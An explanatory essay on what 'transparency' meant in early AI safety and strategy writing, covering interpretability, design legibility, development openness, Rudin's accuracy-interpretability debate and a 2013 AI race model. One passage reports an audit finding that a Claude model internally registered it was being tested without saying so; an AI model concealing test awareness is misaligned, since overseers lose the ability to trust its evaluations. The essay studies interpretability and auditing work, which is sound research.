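# What "transparency" meant in early AI safety and AI strategy writing

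## Three things the word "transparency" can mean

Early writers on AI safety and AI strategy used "transparency" for at least three things: seeing how a trained model works inside, building a system whose design its makers understand, and letting outsiders see what an AI project is doing. These writers belonged to a small community of computer scientists, philosophers and policy researchers who wrote, between about 2011 and 2019, about how advanced AI might cause great harm and how to prevent it. AI safety was the part of this work that concerned the systems themselves, while AI strategy concerned the companies and governments that would build them.

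A call for more transparency could therefore be a call for a research programme, for a different way of building AI, or for a company to publish its work. These can conflict. A lab may help a competitor by publishing its methods, but not by inspecting its own model in private. Finding out whether the shared word led people to confuse one safety priority with another requires reading particular texts, with a fixed vocabulary and some background on how current AI systems work.

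### Weights and rules

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a photograph or a sentence, and the output might encode the label "cat" or the next word. In between are layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a multiplier, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the calculation is

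h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where b is a constant and f might, for example, replace any negative sum with zero. The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are weights. Together with constants like b they make up the model's parameters, though people often say "weights" for the whole set.

Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a vast number of examples, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes about the models behind today's most capable systems.

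A programmer at a bank might write a rule by hand that refuses a loan if the applicant missed three payments in the past year. Anyone can read what the rule does, and the programmer can explain why it is there. If the bank instead trains a network on old loan records, the network might contain a weight of 0.37 between the 112th unit of one layer and the 40th unit of the next. The number is visible, but neither unit has a name, no one chose 0.37 for a reason, and its effect on any decision depends on thousands of other weights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which a machine can run directly but a person has to reverse engineer.

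One might hope to name the units one at a time and then read the weights as links between named things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, review why this is hard. A single unit may respond both to images of cats and to images of cars. A leading explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features (roughly, distinct properties of the input) than it has units, by giving each feature a combination of units that overlaps with the others. Their illustration is a toy network that squeezes five features, x, through a layer of only two units and then tries to recover them:

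h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is the table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Two units cannot store five independent numbers. But if the features seldom occur together, the network can give each its own direction in the two units' plane, and the overlaps cause little error, although neither unit then represents a single feature.

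Researchers still dispute how far this holds in large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons are therefore useful clues to what a model does, but they fall some way short of a full account.

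Researchers have fully explained some very small pieces of behaviour. OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others, and then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do a given task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a circuit with two neurons and one attention step (an operation that fetches information from earlier in the text). It records which mark opened the string and copies that mark to the end. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task if the circuit's few connections are cut.

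### Definitions

*Internal transparency* means that people can tell from a trained model's internals how it produces its outputs. The quotation-mark circuit is a small example. This kind of transparency is now usually called interpretability, and it includes the "mechanistic transparency" that the researcher Daniel Filan wrote about in 2018.

*Design legibility* means that the builders understand why the system works because they made it from parts and principles they understand. To achieve internal transparency, an interpretability researcher starts from a finished model and works back to an explanation, whereas the builder of a legible system has the explanation first. OpenAI's sparse models fall somewhere between the two, because the researchers built them to be easier to inspect but still had to find the mechanisms that training produced.

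*Development openness* is the degree to which an AI project lets outsiders, including rivals and states, see its work. It has two parts (the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a more detailed list in 2016). *Technical openness* is the release of code, weights, data, algorithms or scientific results. *Strategic openness* is the disclosure of capabilities, goals, plans, safety practices or governance. A company can offer one without the other. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not release their weights, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

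*Transparency of use* means that the public can find out who uses an AI system and for what. A government could publish the source code of a risk-scoring program without admitting that its police use it, or it could announce that they use it and keep the code secret.

### Three systems that pull the senses apart

A tax office's staff might write forty rules for choosing which returns to audit. They can justify each rule and work out what the whole set will do with any return, but they share none of this outside the office. This system has design legibility but no development openness. It also has internal transparency without further work, because there is no trained model to decipher.

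Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the reverse. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is an open-weights model, meaning that its trained parameters, all 2.8 trillion of them, are free to download. Someone who read them all would learn very little about the model. The Kimi launch page describes further training by trial and reward across hundreds of task domains, so Moonshot can say what it trained the model to do, but nobody, including Moonshot, can fully explain how the weights do it.

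That last claim is based on the state of the whole field, not on anything specific to Moonshot. OpenAI says its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation are still unexplained. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now puts more of its effort into work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse engineering.

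Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model whose owner has good tools for looking inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Activations (h in the formula above) are the numbers a network computes while it works on a particular input, whereas its weights stay fixed. The tool uses two copies of the language model. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must have carried much of the information in them.

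Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic's staff thus have partial internal transparency into a model whose weights outsiders cannot download.

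Each kind of transparency can occur without the others, but they still affect one another. Shone and Dunlap could run their experiments because other developers had released weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models. Technical openness gives outsiders the material for interpretability research, but they still have to do the research.

### What a proposal exposes, to whom, and why

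Knowing which sense of "transparency" an author has in mind is not enough to know what the author hopes to gain from it. Three questions therefore apply to each text and episode from 2011 to 2019 discussed below: what the proposal exposes, to whom, and what safety benefit its author claims.

The answers can differ greatly, even between two pieces of work from the same company. The natural language autoencoders expose a model's activations to the company's auditors, who want to catch unsafe behaviour before release. The published measurements expose facts about the company's research to the public, third parties and governments, so that they can follow how fast AI development is moving. Someone could praise both as transparency, but neither could replace the other.

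The question of audience matters most in AI strategy, because information that is helpful to share with one audience can be harmful to share with another. A report on a lab's progress might reassure a regulator but also push a rival to cut safety work to catch up. Writers on AI risk call this kind of competition a race dynamic.

### Two classifications from 2016

Like writers on AI risk, people asking about credit scores, spam filters and no-fly lists had to sort out these meanings. They often spoke of a "black box", a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, but that phrase is ambiguous too. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is proprietary.

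The social scientist Jenna Burrell had already identified three sources of opacity, the opposite of transparency, in a 2016 paper. *What's happening inside the black box?*, a commentary from February of that year, describes all three, and its author admits to having conflated them in earlier work.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. Companies hide an algorithm because it is a trade secret, or because people who knew how it worked could game it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) supports the concern about gaming with an example from lending. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make them better able to repay. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, people can undo it by changing secrecy laws or appointing auditors to examine the algorithms in the public interest.

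Technical illiteracy is another source of opacity. Even if every company published its source code, most citizens could not read it. The remedies are education and specialist journalists who can explain the code to the public.

The remaining source is the nature of learning algorithms. They alter their own rules while working through billions of examples with thousands of properties each, so even experts cannot say which rules produced a result. Neither new laws nor better schooling would help much. The commentary's remedy is to redesign systems so that they do not depend on such algorithms. Hand-written software can also lack design legibility, and the commentary places some of it under this heading because large teams often cobble programs together from older code.

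In the terms above, Burrell's deliberate secrecy is a lack of development openness, mostly of the technical kind, although Burrell was concerned with the people an algorithm classifies and hardly with rival developers or states. Opacity from the nature of learning algorithms is a lack of internal transparency, and the proposed remedy is design legibility. Technical illiteracy matches none of the three senses but relates to the question "to whom?", since the same code can be clear to a programmer and opaque to the person whose loan application it rejects.

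Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, meant something narrower by transparency. Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which cover what else can be learned from it, and then divided transparency into three kinds.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that the work needed for one prediction doesn't always grow in proportion to a model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, routes each input through only part of the network, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. At one multiplication a second, a person would still need some 3,300 years for a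 single pass. Rule lists and decision trees have a reputation for clarity, but by this test an unwieldy list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* requires each of a model's inputs, parameters and calculations to have an intuitive explanation. One branch of a decision tree might mean "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against trusting such explanations too easily. In a simple model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

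*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data no one has seen yet. They had no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Simulatability and decomposability are forms of internal transparency, the first for the whole model and the second for its parts. Algorithmic transparency is closest to design legibility but matches it only partly, because someone can fully understand a training procedure and still have little idea what the resulting model has learned. Lipton's scheme doesn't cover development openness, so a company could keep a simulatable model secret without making it any less transparent by his definitions.

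Later papers adopted Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a tiny neural network could be simulatable even if nobody can prove anything about its training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three terms and credits Lipton, but defines algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. This definition describes the finished model's calculations, which Lipton covered under simulatability and decomposability, and leaves out the training procedure.

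## Choosing AI methods that programmers can inspect, 2011 to 2013

One way to make an AI system understandable is to build it with a method whose results people can read. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this with a story about a bank, which opens their handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter circulated as a draft from 2011 and came out in print in 2014. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

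### A bank that does not know anyone's race

The bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank answers that this is impossible, because the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten real applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

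An algorithm can do this if it relies on something that goes along with race. In the story the culprit is address data on people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. Suppose the algorithm rejects 60% of these people and 20% of everyone else, and that half of the black applicants but only a tenth of the white ones come from such areas. The rejection rates are then

black applicants: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

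white applicants: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%

How easily an auditor could discover this depends on the method. A decision tree is a series of questions about the applicant, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The auditor can follow one accepted and one rejected applicant down the tree and see which question separated them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a table of how probable its values are, given the values of the variables that point to it. The auditor can look for a path from "previous address" to "will repay" and read the tables along it. In a neural network, the rule is spread across many weights, so there is no one place to look for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" such a network, or a program produced by simulated evolution, was judging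 applicants by race.

This was too pessimistic, at least for a bank. An auditor could change only the address on an application and see whether the decision changes. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes "Quantitative Input Influence" measures, which work on many kinds of model and estimate how much each variable, or combination of variables, contributed to an outcome such as a refused loan. The tree still has an advantage, because the auditor can read the exact rule instead of relying on an estimate of which variables mattered.

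Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted programmers and auditors to be able to see the algorithm's decision rule, so that they could find and correct unfair treatment. This is internal transparency, and the bank gets it by choosing the right method. It falls a little short of design legibility, because training determines the tree's questions and the programmers learn them by reading the finished tree.

Transparency was only one of the properties Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for. They thought people should be able to predict the algorithms that govern them, just as they can sign contracts with some confidence because judges follow precedent. A program that scans luggage for bombs must also withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws. They also wanted somebody to be answerable for failures. They feared that officials would use a machine's seemingly neutral verdict to avoid blame, and that a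 manual override would do little good if the official who used it would be blamed for a bad result.

Later in the chapter they turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problem, as people can, including ones its engineers never thought of. They expected reading a system's rules to help much less here. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gave up the ability to predict its individual moves, because a machine limited to moves they had chosen could not have played better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves tended towards winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that engineers would have to verify what an AGI is trying to do, which is much harder than finding a suspicious question in a decision tree.

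### The common view in 2013

In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, looked at the same preference across AI as a whole. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes what he called a common view, partly to question it. On this view, testing a system as a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but people who can inspect its workings have more ways to verify it. Unfortunately, many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent.

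Testing alone leaves a gap because nobody can try every input. A system with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. For the trade-off between transparency and capability, Muehlhauser relied on a 2009 work on safety-related applications by Nusser, who wrote that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, whereas rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. Muehlhauser also cited a 2003 graph that placed a few methods on two axes, transparency and usefulness across many problems, and thought the trend held more broadly. This is fairly thin support for a general rule, but Muehlhauser drew from it the strong conclusion that in safety-critical systems, "and especially for AGI", reliability should come before capability.

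Muehlhauser then judged three families of methods. Muehlhauser considered machine learning mostly opaque, except for decision trees and Bayesian networks, and quoted the passage about the bank. Researchers had begun trying to make neural networks less opaque. Some extracted readable rules from a trained network so that engineers could analyze the rules for safety. Others searched for the inputs that most strongly activate a particular unit. Muehlhauser called the rule-extraction methods "fairly primitive" but thought more research could make them useful.

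Evolutionary algorithms were no easier to inspect. They generate many candidate solutions, keep the best, alter and recombine them, and repeat. Because selection depends only on results, the winning programs are often long and full of parts that contribute nothing. Finding the part that produces the result can take great effort and is sometimes almost impossible.

A logical system's knowledge and methods of reasoning are statements in a formal language, which programmers usually write by hand. This gives the system almost complete design legibility. Each statement has a precise meaning, and anyone who knows the language can check whether two statements conflict. Some logical systems also suit formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers had applied it to computer chips, flight control software, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems.

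Muehlhauser quoted practitioners at length on the limits of such proofs. The proofs take a lot of time and skill, and may be practical only for modest systems. In one project often cited as a major success for formal methods, engineers applied them to about a tenth of the system. The deeper problem is that a proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If a pacemaker's specification omits some condition of the heart, software that meets it can still fail the patient. Hardware faults, user errors and clashes between software versions can also cause a program to fail even if it has been proven correct. This looks like a serious obstacle for an AGI, which would have to act in situations that nobody foresaw.

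### Labels do much of the work

The essay ends with three open questions. First, Muehlhauser suspected that a logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but wondered whether that would still hold with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the network for the probability of a statement, which may not be possible with the rules. Second, a system's family might be a poor guide to its transparency, since programmers can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. Third, some of what people call a system's transparency might come from its interface. Muehlhauser mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display.

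Muehlhauser added in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily any more transparent than a large neural network. This limits what we can conclude from the story of the bank, where the variables come from an application form and everyone knows what "previous address" means. Programmers have no such labels for concepts that a system forms on its own.

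John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, later based an argument on this point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, and both can make a pavement wet. The words in the diagram make it look very clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If random strings replace the words, the reader is left with unexplained nodes, much as in a neural network. For Wentworth, interpretability means matching a model's internal parts to things in the world, which is equally hard in both cases.

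Several readers thought Wentworth had overstated a good point. One noted that a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion matters little. Another argued that people using a Bayesian network at least know what kind of calculation it performs. If researchers found that a neural network was doing probabilistic inference over a huge diagram, they would count this as great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. If these readers are right, transparent methods have a real advantage, but it probably shrinks as systems grow.

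### What readers on LessWrong objected to

Muehlhauser posted a summary of the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, as *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One reader wondered whether transparency had become a "lost purpose", something people pursue after losing sight of the original aim, in this case safety. The reader said that a sufficiently complex system is too hard to validate however transparent its design, and suggested building systems in layers that engineers can verify one at a time, or in ways that make the results easy to check. Another replied that verifying each layer already requires access to the system's structure. This seems right, so the suggestion is better understood as a way of using transparency than as an alternative to it.

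A reader also objected to Muehlhauser's remark about asking a Bayesian network what it "believes about X", pointing out that this works only if some node means exactly what people mean by X and they know which node it is. Somebody replied that such a network can handle many questions that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. But A and B still need to mean what the person asking thinks they mean.

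The longest exchange began when a reader denied that transparency helps security reviews at all. The reader argued that comments, variable names and even indentation suggest what code is for, so reviewers skip the tests that would have exposed its faults. This reader thought it would be better to have two teams write the program separately and test each other's finished versions without seeing the code. Another reader replied that the objector was "thinking about transparency differently" from Muehlhauser, who had formal proof in mind rather than informal reading.

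The replying reader gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. The number of steps it takes to sort n items is usually roughly proportional to n log n, but for a few unlucky lists it is closer to n². For a million items, that means a trillion steps instead of about 20 million. A tester who tries a thousand random lists will probably miss the unlucky ones, but an attacker who has studied the code can construct one and bring the system to a halt. The objector answered that competent black-box testers don't rely on random lists alone.

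Here the word clearly did cause a small misunderstanding. The two readers disagreed about whether "transparent" code means code that people can read or code that they can prove things about, and one of them noticed the problem in the first reply. Neither confused inspecting a system with publishing a company's work.

### One recommendation, two research programmes

Muehlhauser thought the common view suggested an opportunity for "differential technological development", which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. People could invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods and in techniques that make opaque methods more transparent.

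These are different research programmes. Researchers in the first try to make methods such as logic or Bayesian networks good enough to replace neural networks, so they work mainly towards design legibility. Researchers in the second expect neural networks to remain in use and try to achieve internal transparency by learning to interpret them. Funding both can make sense as a hedge, because the first effort is largely wasted if transparent methods never catch up and the second is largely wasted if they do. Muehlhauser did not discuss how to divide the money.

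The essay names the two programmes separately, so it did not confuse them, but the shared word made it easy to present them as one policy. MIRI clearly preferred work that aimed at safety from the ground up. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of an October discussion published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky considered this necessary because he knew of no technique that could make a powerful AI built of "arbitrary stuff" safe, and he was not counting on anyone to find one. Muehlhauser offered an imperfect comparison with the way engineers develop autopilot software.

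### Is the trade-off real?

The first programme would be much more attractive if transparent methods were as capable as opaque ones, or nearly so. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that they are for many important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is about courts, hospitals and lenders, not AGI, but in it Rudin rejects as a myth the belief that Muehlhauser had taken from Nusser, that accuracy and interpretability must conflict.

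One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A learning algorithm found these rules by minimising

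share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place.

This example is weaker evidence about opaque machine learning than it seems. Rudin acknowledged that experts designed COMPAS without any standard learning algorithm, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, so the comparison mostly supports technical openness.

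Rudin's other cases fit the claim better. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models were just as accurate, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Researchers made larger gains when they understood a model's results well enough to correct the data and try again. For images, Rudin described neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and that are about as accurate as ordinary networks. But a final layer makes these comparisons, and it sits on top of an ordinary network whose calculations are still just as hard to read.

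Rudin also suggested why accurate and simple models might often exist. Take all the models whose error is close to the best achievable:

R = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

If many different models are accurate on the data, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. Rudin offered this as a hypothesis, and thought it likely because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adds that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Whether that happens depends on the problem, so it makes little sense to ask whether the trade-off exists in general.

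Rudin limited the strongest claims to structured data with meaningful features, such as a spreadsheet with columns for age and income, and accepted that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. Later comparisons on structured data mostly support this. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a study of nearly 100 datasets in which using a clearer model did not reduce accuracy in almost 70% of cases, but did in the other 30% or so. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues found that opaque models were more accurate on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, but only by a limited margin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very sparse models took much longer to train, as Rudin had warned they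 might.

Rudin's case is strongest in mortgage lending. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes new kinds of model that seem to be both highly accurate and interpretable on the data lenders use. In biology, however, *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to Rudin that inherently interpretable models cannot adequately describe many interesting problems. It also cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

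*It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, challenges an assumption that Rudin shared with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that people understand decision trees better than black boxes. Participants were shown models that predicted students' grades and house prices, and had to anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature. They did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes. When they saw a decision tree, many chose the feature in its first question, whether or not it was the most important one. These participants were ordinary users, and a trained auditor with time to trace a rule might do better.

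Rudin had little faith in explaining black boxes after the fact, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Such a model could predict the bank's decisions well but give the wrong explanation, for example that the bank rejects applicants because they are black, when the bank's algorithm uses only their addresses. This is a good reason to distrust imitations, but it applies less to research on a network's own weights and activations.

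### After neural networks won

One LessWrong reader had asked Muehlhauser how sure anyone could be that a transparent program would be powerful enough. For general-purpose AI, that doubt has so far looked justified. The leading systems are neural networks trained on text and images, and Rudin's evidence from spreadsheets has little bearing on that kind of data. Muehlhauser's first recommendation is still good advice for a mortgage lender, but nobody has built a competitive general AI system from logic or decision trees.

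In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that nobody is likely to find a clearer design for general intelligence. The essay points out that evolution and decades of human engineering have produced general intelligence only from large numbers of simple connected units. In 1a3orn's view, most of the difficulty of reading a model comes from its subject matter. Any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent a vast amount about the world, and would be hard to read whatever its form. 1a3orn admitted that this falls short of a proof, and past failures may partly reflect where researchers put their effort. But the argument shifts the burden of proof onto those who believe a clearer design is available.

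One compromise is to keep neural networks and force more structure on them. According to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, gentle pressure toward structure leaves the network almost as messy as before, while a useful degree of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A company racing its competitors would find it hard to accept that loss of efficiency. MIRI later looked for a new kind of AI design, while the companies that build neural networks set up interpretability teams and took up Muehlhauser's second recommendation.

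## A 2013 model in which knowing rivals' progress raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. In the model, the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the paper as a short technical report in October 2013, two months after Muehlhauser argued for AI systems that programmers can inspect. Bostrom later made a wider argument about openness and racing.

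The paper uses the word "information", not "transparency", but its subject is a kind of strategic openness in which a team reveals to its rivals how capable it is. The safety benefit the paper claims comes mostly from keeping that capability secret.

### How the race works

Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

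score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level, s. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

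The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. If μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh that point, but if μ is small, a team can easily beat a more capable rival by dropping precautions.

The model represents safety as a single number and leaves out whether anyone understands an AI's internals. A team might reach 0.9 through interpretability research, a legible design or years of testing, and the equations would be the same. A team could also know exactly how far ahead its rivals are without understanding how its own system works.

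### What the leader does when both teams know everything

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither team would want to change on its own.

If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability s. A success is worth 1 − e to the laggard, so the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

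The laggard could instead overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, its safety must be lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so it can be at most just under s − Δ. This is also the laggard's expected payoff, because its own success is worth 1. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the laggard into overtaking, so it chooses

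s = min(1, Δ/e)

This matches the paper, which gives the leader's safety as Δ/e if that is below 1 and as 1 otherwise. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's safety, 1 − e times the leader's. When Δ is smaller than e, the two scores are equal. The leader then wins if ties go to it, but would lose if it were any more careful.

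With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The laggard expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it gives way and slightly less than 0.1 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen 0.3, the laggard could have overtaken with a safety level just under 0.2 and expected a payoff of the same size, more than the 0.15 it would get by giving way.

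With a larger lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution. Greater enmity reduces safety. At e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, no team knows any capability, even its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is worth ε × se/μ. The team loses ε/2 from the lower safety, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(2e), with s capped at 1.

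In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
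|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Either of the other two cases can be the most dangerous, depending on the model's parameters. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everything, even two very strong teams will take risks if their capabilities are close. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Full knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case when skill matters a lot.

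The bottom row of the table is an exception to the abstract's claim that more knowledge means more danger. The abstract doesn't mention it, but the body of the paper states that full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer under the formulas until μ reaches about 1.67.

The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when μ and enmity are low, and keeping it secret when either is higher. But it also recommends reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects, and sharing technologies or discoveries, and it notes in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. So technical openness might make a race safer by turning rivals into partners, even where revealing who is ahead would make it more dangerous.

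### A reward for any lead, however small

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, traces the result to the 2013 model's assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win, even if it leads by only a millionth of a point. The post calls this a "cliff" in the payoffs. A team that is barely behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a negligible amount of safety, which is nearly always worth it. Its rival can then do the same.

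The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so that moving resources from safety to capability raises the chance of winning only gradually. A team should then make the move only if

(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

The right-hand side compares what the team can expect if the rival wins with what it can expect if it wins itself. It cannot exceed 1 as long as a rival's safe AI is worth at least as much as a disaster. Suppose moving staff away from safety work would cut the chance of a safe AI from 80% to 76%, a relative fall of 5%, and raise the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%. The ratio is 2.5, which is above 1, so the team should leave its staff where they are, however much it dislikes the rival. If the rival is so careful that its victory would be the better outcome, the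 team should move resources towards safety.

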